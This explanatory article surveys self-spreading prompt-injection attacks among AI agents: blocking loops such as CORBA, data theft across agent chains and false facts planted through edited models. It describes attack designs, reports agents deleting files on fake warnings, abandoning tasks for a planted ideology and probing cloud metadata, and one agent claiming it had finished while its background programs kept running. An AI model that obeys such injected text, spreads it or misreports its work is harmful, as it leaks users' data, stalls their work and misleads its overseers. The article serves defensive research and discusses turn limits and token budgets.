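# Self-spreading attacks between AI agents that block, misinform or steal data

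## What is a self-spreading attack, and how does it differ from a jailbreak?

A self-spreading attack is text that makes each AI agent it reaches pass it on to other agents. The text usually also contains something harmful, such as an instruction to send private data away, a false claim or a task that never ends. People often compare these attacks to computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, but here a language model copies text written in ordinary language. The attacks became possible once developers gave language models access to mail, databases and code, and connected several models so that the output of one became the input of another.

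### Agents and what they read

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that acts over several steps with tools, files or messages. Software around the model carries out what the model writes, such as a database query, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes agents in terms of this loop in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The loop also makes agents vulnerable, because whatever a tool returns becomes input to the next decision. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or share files to do a task.

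A small firm might use three AI agents. An email assistant reads incoming mail and drafts replies, and it is the only one of the three that handles text from strangers. A database agent can look up customer records, and a coding agent writes and runs programs that can reach the internet. An employee types a single request, such as "answer today's customer mail and update the complaints chart", and the agents divide the work by sending one another messages. This setup follows an example in *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), one of the first studies of attacks that pass between agents.

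The model's context is all the input it has when it produces its next output. That includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and usually comes first, then the employee's request, messages from other agents and tool results. It may also include text from a retrieval store, a searchable collection of past messages or documents. For example, the email assistant might retrieve earlier letters from the same customer. Many agents also have an instruction file, with a name like AGENTS.md or SOUL.md. The software loads it into the system prompt at each start, and often the agent itself can edit it.

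The context disappears when the conversation ends, but the retrieval store and the instruction file stay. An attack that gets into either is persistent, meaning it survives the conversation that delivered it. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that makes an agent copy it into AGENTS.md, so that it takes effect again at the start of every session.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case close to the firm's. A user asks an agent to deal with the overnight email, and a message from an attacker causes the agent to look for the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The user makes no mistake and may never see the message.

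Older technologies had the same weakness and fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Phone companies fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers prevented this by writing queries in a way that stops the database from treating a user's entry as a command.

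In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that neither cure carries over to language models. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, which gave engineers a real boundary to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model processes both instructions as text to continue from. Detectors, special training and markings around untrusted text add a distinction that the underlying system doesn't make. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone can manipulate into using privileges they don't have themselves.

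Models receive labels that separate a user's words from a tool's output, and they form some internal picture of who is speaking. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the source of a text more by how it sounds than by its label. A command on a webpage that reads like a user's request ends up in the same region of the model's internal representation as a real request. To test this, the researchers inserted fabricated reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, into prompts and tool outputs. These forgeries succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models, compared with baselines near zero. The measured degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would succeed before the model produced any output.

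Training can make models more resistant to prompt injection. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 Sol model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and reported in July 2026 that the model failed six times less often on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection. But OpenAI has also said that the problem may never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Attackers also adapt. OpenAI notes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster tells a plausible story, and rely less on crude commands to ignore earlier instructions.

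The firm can no longer assume that reading is safe. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that reading hostile text can change how an agent chooses its next action. Security engineers usually associate that kind of corruption with writing to a system, and worry that reading will leak its secrets. The attacker needs no password or access to the firm's files, and may only need to send a message that the email assistant opens.

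### Getting obeyed, doing something, getting passed on

Getting the email assistant to obey does not achieve much by itself. If the attacker wants the customer records, for example, the assistant can neither read them nor send them out. The text in the email therefore has to meet three requirements. First, it must get the assistant to follow it instead of the employee's request. Second, it must carry a payload, which is what the attack makes an agent do or believe apart from passing it on. Here, the payload is to collect the records and send them to an outside address. Third, it must get passed on, so the assistant includes it in its message to the database agent. The database agent adds the records and forwards everything to the coding agent, whose program sends the records to the outside address. Each transfer from one agent to the next is a hop, and an agent that has taken up the attack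 and is disposed to pass it on is an infected agent.

Lee and Tiwari built and tested an attack of this design. They list four components instead of three, but the extra one, a running note in which each agent records what it has found, serves the payload. Their experiments also show that getting passed on is a separate job. They compared the full attack with a version that had no copying part and only got the first agent to repeat a command to the second. When each agent saw only part of its predecessors' messages, the version without copying struggled to get past the second agent, so it was of little use for a theft that needs three. When every agent saw the whole message history, copying mattered less. It raised the success of scams, malicious links and manipulated content by about 14% on GPT-4o, but in data theft with more than three agents the simpler version did better, by about 8%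 on average. Lee and Tiwari suspect that copying a long prompt interfered with the theft.

Those results come from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's systems. Newer models can still act on both a payload and a copying instruction. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports a September 2026 disclosure by OpenAI that covers GPT-5.5 and research models based on GPT-5.4-mini. In one case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, the injection contained an instruction to append the full original message to the agent's reply, which many mail programs do anyway. All of this happened in simulation, and OpenAI's examples show a single agent making a copy, not a chain of agents infecting one another.

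The three jobs can also be separated in other ways. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the payload to the symptoms of a disease, which a virus may or may not cause while it spreads. The paper also notes that a shared retrieval store can do the copying instead of an agent if it saves every incoming message word for word. In a broad sense, even obedience is optional, because an agent that accepts a false statement as fact can repeat it to a colleague without following any instruction to do so.

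### Where a jailbreak comes in

A jailbreak is text that gets a model to do what its safety training makes it refuse. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. It divides an attack into stages, using a scheme borrowed from the study of conventional malware. Prompt injection gets the text into the model's context, and jailbreaking overcomes a restriction that would otherwise block the request. Persistence, spreading and the attacker's final objective are further stages. An attacker can skip some stages. For example, if the injected text asks only for things the model would normally do, getting it into the context may be enough.

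The theft at the firm fits that description. The email assistant quotes a message to a colleague, the database agent looks up customers, and the coding agent writes a program that sends data to a web address. The firm set up the agents to do these things. The sequence is harmful because of who asked for it and where the data goes, and neither has to be visible in any single step. This is one reason a model's training to refuse harmful requests can fail to stop it.

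A self-spreading attack can use a jailbreak to get an agent to carry out a step it would otherwise refuse. Brodt and colleagues classify Morris II, a self-copying email prompt from 2024, as using a role-play jailbreak. A jailbreak could also be the attack's payload, in the form of text that spreads from agent to agent to stop each one from refusing requests. NIST classifies that aim separately from other attack aims, as misuse enablement.

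How often attacks need a jailbreak depends on the definition. Brodt and colleagues count text that overrides either the model's safety training or the application's system prompt, and they list a jailbreaking stage for all but three of the thirty-six incidents and studies in their table. Some entries stretch the term. For example, the entry for an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot is automatic tool invocation, and it is hard to see what refusal the attacker overcame. The count would be much lower if it included only attacks that override safety training.

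### Sorting attacks by what they damage

NIST classifies attacks by the system property the attacker wants to damage. Availability means people can use the system when they need it. Integrity means the system does what its owners intend and produces sound output. Confidentiality, which NIST places under privacy, means restricted information is accessible only to those authorized to have it. Three kinds of self-spreading attack correspond to these properties, and a fourth spans all three.

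| Kind of attack | What it might do at the firm | What it damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking | The agents repeat a useless step or hand the same work back and forth, and no customer gets a reply | Availability |
| False knowledge | The email assistant accepts a wrong bank account for a supplier, and the other agents repeat it | Integrity |
| Data theft | Customer records leave through the coding agent | Confidentiality |
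| Spreading a goal or an action | The agents take up a cause and turn the firm's work towards it | Mixed |

The attacks are sorted by payload, so one method of spreading can appear in several rows. Lee and Tiwari list data theft, denial of service, disinformation, scams and malicious links as possible payloads for their attack. Scams and malicious links belong under integrity because the system produces output that serves the attacker, though the person who clicks bears the loss. The payload affects which agents the attack must reach. Data theft must reach one agent with access to the records and one that can send them out of the system. A scam must reach whichever agent writes to the user. In Lee and Tiwari's design, that last agent leaves out the copying instructions, so the user sees only a normal-looking answer with a malicious link.

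The mixed case comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied attacks that implant a belief or goal and attacks that compel a concrete action. In one experiment, six coding agents shared a software project. The researchers planted an ideology in one agent's system prompt and allowed it only to message the others. In a run with a doctrine of AI supremacy, the other agents stopped working on their task, recorded in their memory files that they belonged to a "sovereign network", and began probing the metadata of their cloud environment. A single payload thus compromised availability and integrity and led the agents a step towards breaching confidentiality.

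The attacker does not have to specify the damage in such a case, because agents that adopt a goal work out for themselves how to pursue it. Even a harmless goal can waste agents' time. In another run, the ideology was concern for whales, and a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents spent its time discussing whales and setting up an acoustic preservation project. Papadopoulos and colleagues rate the danger as real but currently limited. They placed the ideology in the first agent themselves, so their experiments do not test whether an outsider could do so.

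Malware that uses a language model to break into computers is a different threat with a similar name. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released such a program on an isolated test network, where it ran a model on captured machines to work out how to break into the next ones. Self-spreading attacks instead copy text from agent to agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* explains that they need no flaw in the software because they exploit the ordinary cycle in which an agent reads something and then acts.

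## How can one prompt stall a whole group of agents?

A blocking attack needs only a simple payload that keeps the firm's three agents busy with something useless. It is a kind of denial-of-service attack, the security term for an attack that makes a service unusable. Researchers tried such attacks first on single language models, then on single agents, and by 2025 on groups of agents that pass the blocking text to one another.

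### From endless replies to repeated actions

A language model writes until it produces a marker that ends its reply or reaches a length limit. Early attacks kept the model from producing the marker. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes one such attack on Meta's LLaMA-2. A specially computed string of words raised the average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019, and the replies soon turned to gibberish. According to the paper, a stricter limit on reply length would have helped.

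Asking a model to repeat a word forever works less well. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the length of the examples used in fine-tuning limits the length of a model's replies. They got past this limit by adding one poisoned example to GPT-4o's fine-tuning data, at a cost of less than $1. Replies grew from about 500 tokens to 16,000, the model's maximum.

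Limiting the length of each reply protects an agent much less, because an agent calls its model many times. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool that draws an agent into a long chain of calls. The agent still completes the task correctly, but the cost grows with the number of calls.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, attacked an agent's actions instead of its replies. They added an instruction to the user's request telling the agent to keep repeating its last action. An agent that obeyed repeated the action until it reached its software's iteration limit. The researchers ran 144 test cases in an emulator, where a second language model made up the tools' responses. Agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of the tasks without an attack and 59.4% with one. Under attack, GPT-4 agents failed 32.1% and Claude 2 agents 88.1%.

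Those figures apply only when the attacker can write into the user's own request. When the researchers put the instruction in an incoming email, it trapped a working Gmail agent in only 20% of cases. An agent that analysed data files ignored the instruction wherever in the file they placed it. When they tested attacks from one agent on another, with the first under the attacker's control, the attack succeeded in 30% of cases between two Gmail agents and in 80% when the data agent sent its results to a Gmail agent. But the instruction was only to repeat, so the second agent had no reason to infect a third.

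### How CORBA works

In a Contagious Recursive Blocking Attack (CORBA), the prompt also copies itself from agent to agent. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a multi-agent system as a graph, T = (A, E), where A is the set of agents and E is the set of edges, the pairs of agents that may exchange messages or pass on instructions. The attacker gives a malicious prompt P to one agent, called the entry agent.

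The first formula defines a blocked agent. Let aᵗ(P) stand for the response of agent a to prompt P at time t. The agent is blocked from time tₘ onward if

for all t ≥ tₘ, aᵗ(P) = R.

Whenever the agent receives P, it returns the same useless response R. This alone would not keep the agent busy for long, because the attacker would have to keep sending P.

The second formula removes that need. It requires the response R to be equivalent to the prompt P that caused it (R ⇔ P), and R travels along an edge from the agent back to itself, which Zhou and colleagues call a self-loop. The agent's output at time t becomes its input at time t + 1, so the agent produces the same output again. In practice, an agent's own messages often stay in the conversation it reads at its next turn.

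The third formula is the same except that the edge leads to a neighbour. If agent a can send messages to agent b, then R reaches b at time t + 1, and b responds to it as a did. CORBA uses both kinds of edge, so each infected agent keeps itself blocked and infects its neighbours. A single output serves as both the payload and the means of copying, whereas other self-spreading attacks need separate text for each. Safety filters mostly let this output through because little in it looks harmful.

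Zhou and colleagues conclude from these formulas that every agent reachable from the entry agent is blocked after some delay d ≥ 0. If the agents k edges from the entry agent are blocked at one step, their neighbours receive the prompt at the next, so the agents k + 1 edges away are blocked too. In a finite network, this continues until there are no new agents to reach. The conclusion assumes that every agent obeys the prompt and copies it correctly every time. Real models sometimes ignore a message or reword it, so experiments are needed to measure how many agents the attack actually blocks.

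### Why the attack is faster in a star than in a chain

Suppose six agents follow the formulas perfectly. In a chain, each agent exchanges messages only with its immediate neighbors. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with the other five, which have no contact with each other. The attacker starts at one end of the chain or at an outer agent of the star.

| Step | Blocked agents in the chain | Blocked agents in the star |
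| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 (the end agent) | 1 (an outer agent) |
| 1 | 2 | 2 (the centre has joined) |
| 2 | 3 | 6 (the centre has reached everyone) |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |

The attack reaches every agent in fewer steps in the star than in the chain, wherever it starts. It takes three steps from either of the two middle agents in the chain and one from the centre of the star. If the attacker picks the entry agent at random, the chain takes 4 steps on average and the star about 1.8. The attack is also easier to interrupt in the chain, because any agent between the two ends that drops the message cuts off every agent beyond it, at least until its neighbour sends the text again. In the star, only the central agent can do that.

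### What the experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues tested CORBA on AutoGen and Camel, two open-source toolkits for building multi-agent systems. They used four commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one set of tests, groups of 3, 5 or 10 agents shared a chat history and sent their messages to everyone. Another set used five network shapes. They ran ten trials of each configuration and chose the entry agent at random.

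They report the share of agents that end up blocked and the number of turns before that share peaks. For comparison, they used the repetition instruction from *Breaking Agents* and added a request that the agent get other agents to repeat their actions too.

CORBA outperformed the older attack most clearly in the tests of network shape. It blocked 88% of the agents in a chain running GPT-4o-mini, while the older attack blocked 43%. The ranges below cover all four models.

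| Network shape | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the older attack | Turns to CORBA's peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Cycle | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

All the percentages behind this table are multiples of one-sixtieth, as six agents over ten trials would produce, so they are comparable with the traces above. The real attacks took longer than the perfect ones, but the gap between chain and star is almost the same, at 2.2 steps by hand and 1.8 to 2.3 turns in the experiments, depending on the model.

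The older attack's results in the chain and cycle also make sense if it spread only one hop. In a six-agent chain, a random entry agent and its immediate neighbours make up 44% of the group on average, and in a cycle they make up 50%. Both numbers are close to the measured ones. The star doesn't fit, since the same calculation gives 44% there and the attack blocked at least 72%. Still, the attack's wording suggests a one-hop limit, because it includes an instruction to make other agents repeat an action but no instruction to pass on the request itself. Lee and Tiwari's attack without a copying part also had trouble getting past the second agent.

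Zhou and colleagues also let six agents talk freely, without a task that would end the conversation. CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns. These tests included models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.1 70B.

### Where the results are weaker

CORBA's advantage over the older attack shrinks when all agents can read the same chat history. With GPT-3.5 Turbo in AutoGen, CORBA blocked 22% of a five-agent group, while the older attack blocked 74%. The older attack also did better with three agents, and the two were about equal with ten. Across all 24 combinations of toolkit, model and group size, the older attack blocked more agents in eight and tied in two. CORBA's copying text adds little when every message is already broadcast to all agents. It helps more in larger groups. With ten GPT-4o-mini agents in AutoGen, CORBA blocked 79% and the older attack 52%.

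The speed figures from the broadcast tests are harder to accept. CORBA's peak came after 1.6 turns with three agents, 1.8 with five and 1.9 with ten, with identical figures for all four models and both toolkits. It would be odd for an attack that blocks 22% of one group and 98% of another to have exactly the same timing in both. The figures are close to 2 − 1/n for a group of n agents, so they may reflect which agent was the entry agent more than how the models behaved. The metric also gives an excellent score to an attack that blocks a few agents immediately and then stops spreading. In the tests of network shape, the older attack peaked after a single turn, and Zhou and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign of failure.

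Neither metric measures tokens used or money spent, so the experiments are stronger evidence that CORBA makes agents unavailable than that it drains computing resources. Developers have since replaced all four commercial models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models would obey.

Two later papers reran CORBA in other settings. *ACIArena* (2026) kept the network shape fixed and changed the agents' roles, using descriptions written by GPT-4o. The attack's success ranged from nearly perfect to largely ineffective, so an average for "a chain" or "a star" hides a lot of variation caused by roles. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) adapted CORBA to a recommendation system in which agents stand for users and products. These agents regularly reflect on past events and rewrite their memories, which partly removes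 the attack text. The paper therefore predicts lower success rates than in the original experiments, though more connections between agents still generally helped the attack spread.

### Stalling newer agents

Since CORBA, most research on resource exhaustion has focused on single agents, and the attacks have become less noticeable. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text that leads an agent to conclude that its task is unfinished, for example by giving it a false progress report. They tested eight models on 60 tasks with simulated tools. Handwritten texts made the agents take 2.33 times as many steps as usual on average. An automated system that adapted the text to each model raised the average to 3.57 times, with a maximum of 25 times.

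Under the handwritten attacks, GPT-4o-mini took 3.5 times its usual number of steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about twice and GLM-5 only 1.3 times. Agents held up better on tasks such as mathematics, where they could check whether they had an answer. An average of 3.57 times the usual steps is a substantial delay, but far from an endless loop.

An attack can waste a lot of tokens, time and money even when the agent finishes its task. *SkillBloat* (2026) rewrote skills, the packaged instructions a coding agent loads for a particular kind of job. In the worst case, the agent used almost 76 times the normal number of tokens. On one very simple task, the cost of running OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. *OTora* (2026) reports slowdowns of more than ten times with almost no effect on accuracy, so a user who looks only at the answer would see nothing wrong.

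For groups, the best test on newer models comes from Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*. Their attack uses web pages to make two agents delegate work to each other in a circle:

1. A shopping agent, looking for product reviews, follows a link to the attacker's site. A registration form asks for the agent's role and demands that a second agent take part.
2. The shopping agent delegates this to a research agent, which opens a second site. That site names the shopping agent and claims that it must complete a survey first.
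3. The research agent delegates the survey back. The shopping agent starts another delegation while its first one is still waiting for an answer.
4. CrewAI, the toolkit running the agents, can't match the unanswered call to a result, and the whole run crashes.

The websites give each agent its part of the attack, so the attack doesn't copy itself. But it shows that some fairly recent models can still stall one another. Over 36 runs per model, it crashed 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50% with GPT-5.4. It never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, which warned about the scheme in 92% of runs. Adding security instructions to the agents' prompts cut the success rate from 100% to 8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% against GPT-5.2. Asking the agents to plan their steps in advance didn't help.

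Agents can also keep each other busy without being tricked. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord. Someone who did not own the agents asked two of them to respond to each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and designed a protocol for working together without being asked. They used few tokens, under 7,000 a day, so the main concern is that the exchange had no end point.

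An earlier incident in the same project shows that an exchange that looks endless may depend on human prompting. One agent's owner shut it down after seeing such an exchange, but a user was later found to have been prompting the agents every few messages.

### Would a turn limit end the loop?

A turn limit would end CORBA's loop if it covered the whole group. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits in common toolkits. LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK can stop a run after a set number of steps or turns, and AutoGen lets developers define conditions for ending a conversation. The formulas in *CORBA* contain no such limit, so "infinitely recursive" describes the prompt, but not necessarily the system it runs in.

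Stopping the loop doesn't get the task done, though. Suppose the firm ends every group conversation after 20 turns. CORBA reached its peak in fewer than eight turns on average in every network shape, so most of the agents would be useless for at least half the conversation. The firm would avoid an unlimited bill, but its customers would still get no reply. A much lower limit would save more money but also cut off legitimate work.

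The limit must also cover the whole loop. If each agent may take ten steps per incoming message, and each run ends with a message that starts another agent's run, the exchange can continue forever without any agent exceeding its limit. Hou and colleagues built a program that searches source code for loops that no effective limit covers. They scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. Fourteen were conversations among several agents with no limit on turns. One of the others, in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, retried without limit whenever the model returned an empty answer.

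Fewer than one project in a hundred had a confirmed loop, which suggests that most developers set limits or inherit them from their toolkit. The true share with loops is probably somewhat higher. The search covered only Python projects built with eight toolkits, and a later check found seven loops the program had missed. Hou and colleagues advise developers to limit the turns in each run, the number and duration of retries, and the size of the message history.

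Turn limits don't prevent some kinds of damage. The circular delegation that Malla and Siby set up crashes the run after about one round, long before a reasonable limit would apply. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent was asked to monitor a file and started two background programs with no stopping condition. The agent then reported that it had finished, and limiting its turns would not have stopped the programs. In another test, the researchers brought down the mail server by sending ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each.

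A token budget limits resource use more directly than a turn limit, since one turn may use a hundred times as many tokens as another. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put the budget in software that the agent can't change. A gateway handles every call to the model. Before each call, it sets aside the most tokens the call could use, including the reply, from the budget for that part of the task. Afterwards, it records how many the call used. An agent that retries or makes a new plan gets no new budget. If it runs out, it can draw on a reserve that is shared across the whole task and can't be refilled.

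The reserve addresses a difficulty with all hard limits. An agent that stops at the first sign of trouble throws away good work, but letting it retry freely gives the attacker more chances to waste tokens. The output limits tested in *SkillBloat* also sometimes disrupted the task, although they reduced waste. Chen and colleagues report that their system keeps total token use within bounds while ordinary tasks still succeed. It depends on a secure gateway and on the operator being able to independently check that each part of a task is complete. They designed it for misleading tool results, oversized outputs and repeated errors, and did not test it against a prompt that spreads through a group. It should still limit total token use in that case, but the infected agents could use up the budget before doing any of the work.

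## How does false knowledge spread when no agent is told to spread it?

Suppose the firm's email assistant has accepted a fraudster's bank account as a supplier's. The database agent may save the account details and the coding agent may write them into a payment file, because the agents share information as part of their ordinary work. A filter that searches messages for commands would miss the false details because the messages sharing them contain no command.

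### An altered agent on a trusted platform

In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (2024), Ju, Wang and colleagues studied this kind of spread in a group chat. In their scenario, a platform hosts agents from many outside developers, one of whom is the attacker. The attacker can change anything inside their agent's model before it joins, but after that the platform writes every prompt and gives each agent only a harmless role and a topic to discuss. The attacker therefore can't use prompt injection or a jailbreak, and has to build the falsehood into the model itself. For example, in a group of medical agents, one altered specialist might lead the others to a wrong diagnosis.

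The attacker first makes the agent more persuasive. Ju and colleagues had a model answer each question twice, once briefly and once at length with supporting evidence, and then trained it to prefer the long answers. This training contains no falsehood, but it teaches the agent to back up whatever it says, and a language model can write plausible evidence for a false claim as well as for a true one.

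The attacker then changes a single fact. A fact can be written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kenny Lofton, plays, baseball). On one theory of how models store facts, an internal pattern for the subject retrieves the object. In model editing, the attacker finds this pattern and changes what it retrieves, so the model answers "football" while most of its other knowledge stays the same. The altered agent now gives this answer by default, without any instruction to deceive.

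### Does the falsehood need evidence?

Before running the group chat, Ju and colleagues tested how easily a single model adopts a false answer, using 1,000 facts from the CounterFact dataset. LLaMA 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave the false answer 1.4% of the time when the prompt contained only the question. The rate rose to 75.7% when the prompt also asserted the false answer, and to 90.6% when it added evidence that the model itself had invented.

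Evidence made a bigger difference for Vicuna 7B, raising the share of falsehoods it accepted from 47.7% to 87.1%. Gemma 7B already accepted 96% of the bare assertions, so evidence could raise that rate only slightly. On a second dataset, zsRE, LLaMA 3 accepted slightly fewer falsehoods with its own evidence (85.9%) than without (87.4%).

These rates probably overstate how readily the models accepted false information. Developers want a model to use the information in its prompt, and nothing in these prompts contradicted the false answer. In a group, other agents might contradict it.

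### What happened in the group chat

In the main experiment, one altered agent talked for three rounds with four honest agents, which the attacker had not touched. The altered agent spoke first, and every agent read every message. The table shows how often the honest agents gave the false answer on CounterFact, next to the results for a single model.

| Model | Single model, bare assertion | Single model, invented evidence | Honest agents in the group, edited fact only | Honest agents in the group, edited fact and persuasion training |
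| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.7% | 87.1% | 23.1% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75.7% | 90.6% | 36.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.0% | 96.7% | 47.3% | 50.9% |

The full attack convinced honest agents 38–51% of the time on CounterFact and 22–43% on zsRE. Acceptance rose with each round of conversation. The persuasion training nearly doubled the attack's success with Vicuna, the model that had responded most to evidence, but added less than four percentage points with the other two models.

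The honest agents also influenced the altered one. The altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer 98.6% of the time on its own but only 62.7% of the time in the group. Some of the honest agents' acceptance of false answers was shallow. When Ju and colleagues reworded the CounterFact questions, the rate at which honest Gemma agents gave the false answer fell from 50.9% to 28.7%.

Ju and colleagues also tested what they call toxic knowledge, which consists of harmful or insulting false answers written by GPT-4. One changes a man's cause of death from tuberculosis to a drug overdose. Some are nonsense, such as one that locates the mountain Aconcagua in "dumpster diving". Honest agents accepted the toxic answers 15–18% of the time on CounterFact and about 10–11% on zsRE. Ju and colleagues attribute these lower rates to the models' safety training. However, the altered agents also gave the toxic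 answers much less often, in 24–37% of CounterFact cases compared with 62–80% for the merely false ones. Relative to how often the altered agents gave the answers, honest agents accepted toxic ones almost as readily as merely false ones. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the difficulty of planting the claim.

The attack left the models' general ability almost unchanged. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, moved by less than half a percentage point, so screening new agents with such an exam would not reveal that they had been altered. The result for Gemma means little, because its score of 13.7% was already below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

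The platform made the attacker's job easier by asking the agents to discuss the fact that the attacker had edited. On a real platform, that topic might not come up for a long time. The models are also small ones from 2023 and 2024 that developers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### When agents save the conversation

Some agents save their chats in a retrieval store to consult later. Ju and colleagues cut each conversation into 15 pieces, one per agent per round, and stored them alongside the conversations about other facts. They then asked honest agents the same questions outside the chat, with only the retrieved pieces as context.

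When the agents retrieved ten pieces of old messages, they gave the false CounterFact answer 40.5% of the time with Vicuna, 40.4% with LLaMA 3 and 50.7% with Gemma. These rates are almost the same as in the live chat. The rates were 26–32% for zsRE and 4–21% for toxic answers. Other agents can therefore keep giving the wrong answer after the altered agent has left the platform, if someone asks about the subject and the search finds the old messages.

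### Contagion or one loud speaker?

Ju and colleagues' experiments can't establish that honest agents spread the falsehood, although the researchers describe these agents as new propagators and the retrieval test as a second hop. Every honest agent read the altered agent's own messages, so the altered agent could have convinced each of them directly. Acceptance might have grown over the rounds because newly convinced agents repeated the claim, or because the altered agent argued for it three times. The retrieval store also held the altered agent's messages, so an agent that consulted it may have learned the claim directly from them.

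The results for different group sizes fit better with the altered agent persuading the others directly than with newly convinced agents spreading the false knowledge. With Vicuna, acceptance was 45.8% when the altered agent had one listener, 42.3% with four and 28.8% with nine. If newly convinced agents were as persuasive as the altered agent, a larger group would supply more of them, but the altered agent's messages seem to have had less influence in larger groups. This isn't conclusive, because a larger group also has more agents repeating the truth.

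False knowledge is contagious only if honest agents that accept it pass it on to other honest agents. Epidemiologists measure contagion with the reproduction number, which here is the average number of agents that each infected agent infects. An outbreak grows while this number is above one and dies out if it stays below one. To estimate it, an experiment must include agents that never see the source. For example, the source, agent A, could talk only to B, and B only to C, so that any effect on C must come through B. The experiment also needs matching runs in which A is honest, because C might be wrong anyway. C should have some evidence of its own, or it may accept the false claim only because it has nothing else to go on. Removing A partway through would show whether the belief depends on A repeating it.

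### Tests of second-hand spread

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, ran a similar test with opinions instead of facts. Chains of three agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in recall votes. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All received the same official evidence, but only the first agent in each chain saw ten real social-media comments, most of which favoured recall.

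On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent 0.171 towards recall, compared with matching chains that had no comments. The second agent moved 0.105 and the third 0.078. The influence therefore reached agents that never saw the comments, but it was 54% weaker by the third agent. With only three agents, the experiment can't show whether the influence would eventually disappear.

The influence faded because the later agents partly returned to their own reading of the evidence. An agent changed the verdict it received 42% of the time when that verdict differed from the one it would have reached alone. Most of the influence came from the written reasons. When the later agents received the full message, their verdicts differed from their evidence-only verdicts by an average of 0.097, compared with 0.067 when they received only the reasons and 0.021 when they received only the verdict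 and a confidence score. This supports Ju and colleagues' decision to train their agent to argue, at least for questions of opinion.

A copying instruction can make up for some of this loss. In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed one hostile agent among honest ones and added text that made the poisoned material copy itself. They report improvements of about 24% in a line of agents, 19% in a star and 53% in a group of 100. Plain falsehoods carry no such instruction, so distance is likely to weaken them more.

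Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how false facts spread in *When Truth Is Distributed*. They gave five agents partial views of a story in which characters move an object around, and asked where the object ended up. No agent saw every move, but together they had enough information to work out the answer. Two agents saw the final move, and in half the runs one of them lied.

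The study used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with 120 stories for each model. When every agent was honest, a majority of them found the truth in 72.5% of runs. With one liar, that share fell to 14.2%, even though the other witness still gave a true account. The other agents endorsed the liar's account in 71% of their statements and the honest witness's in 25%.

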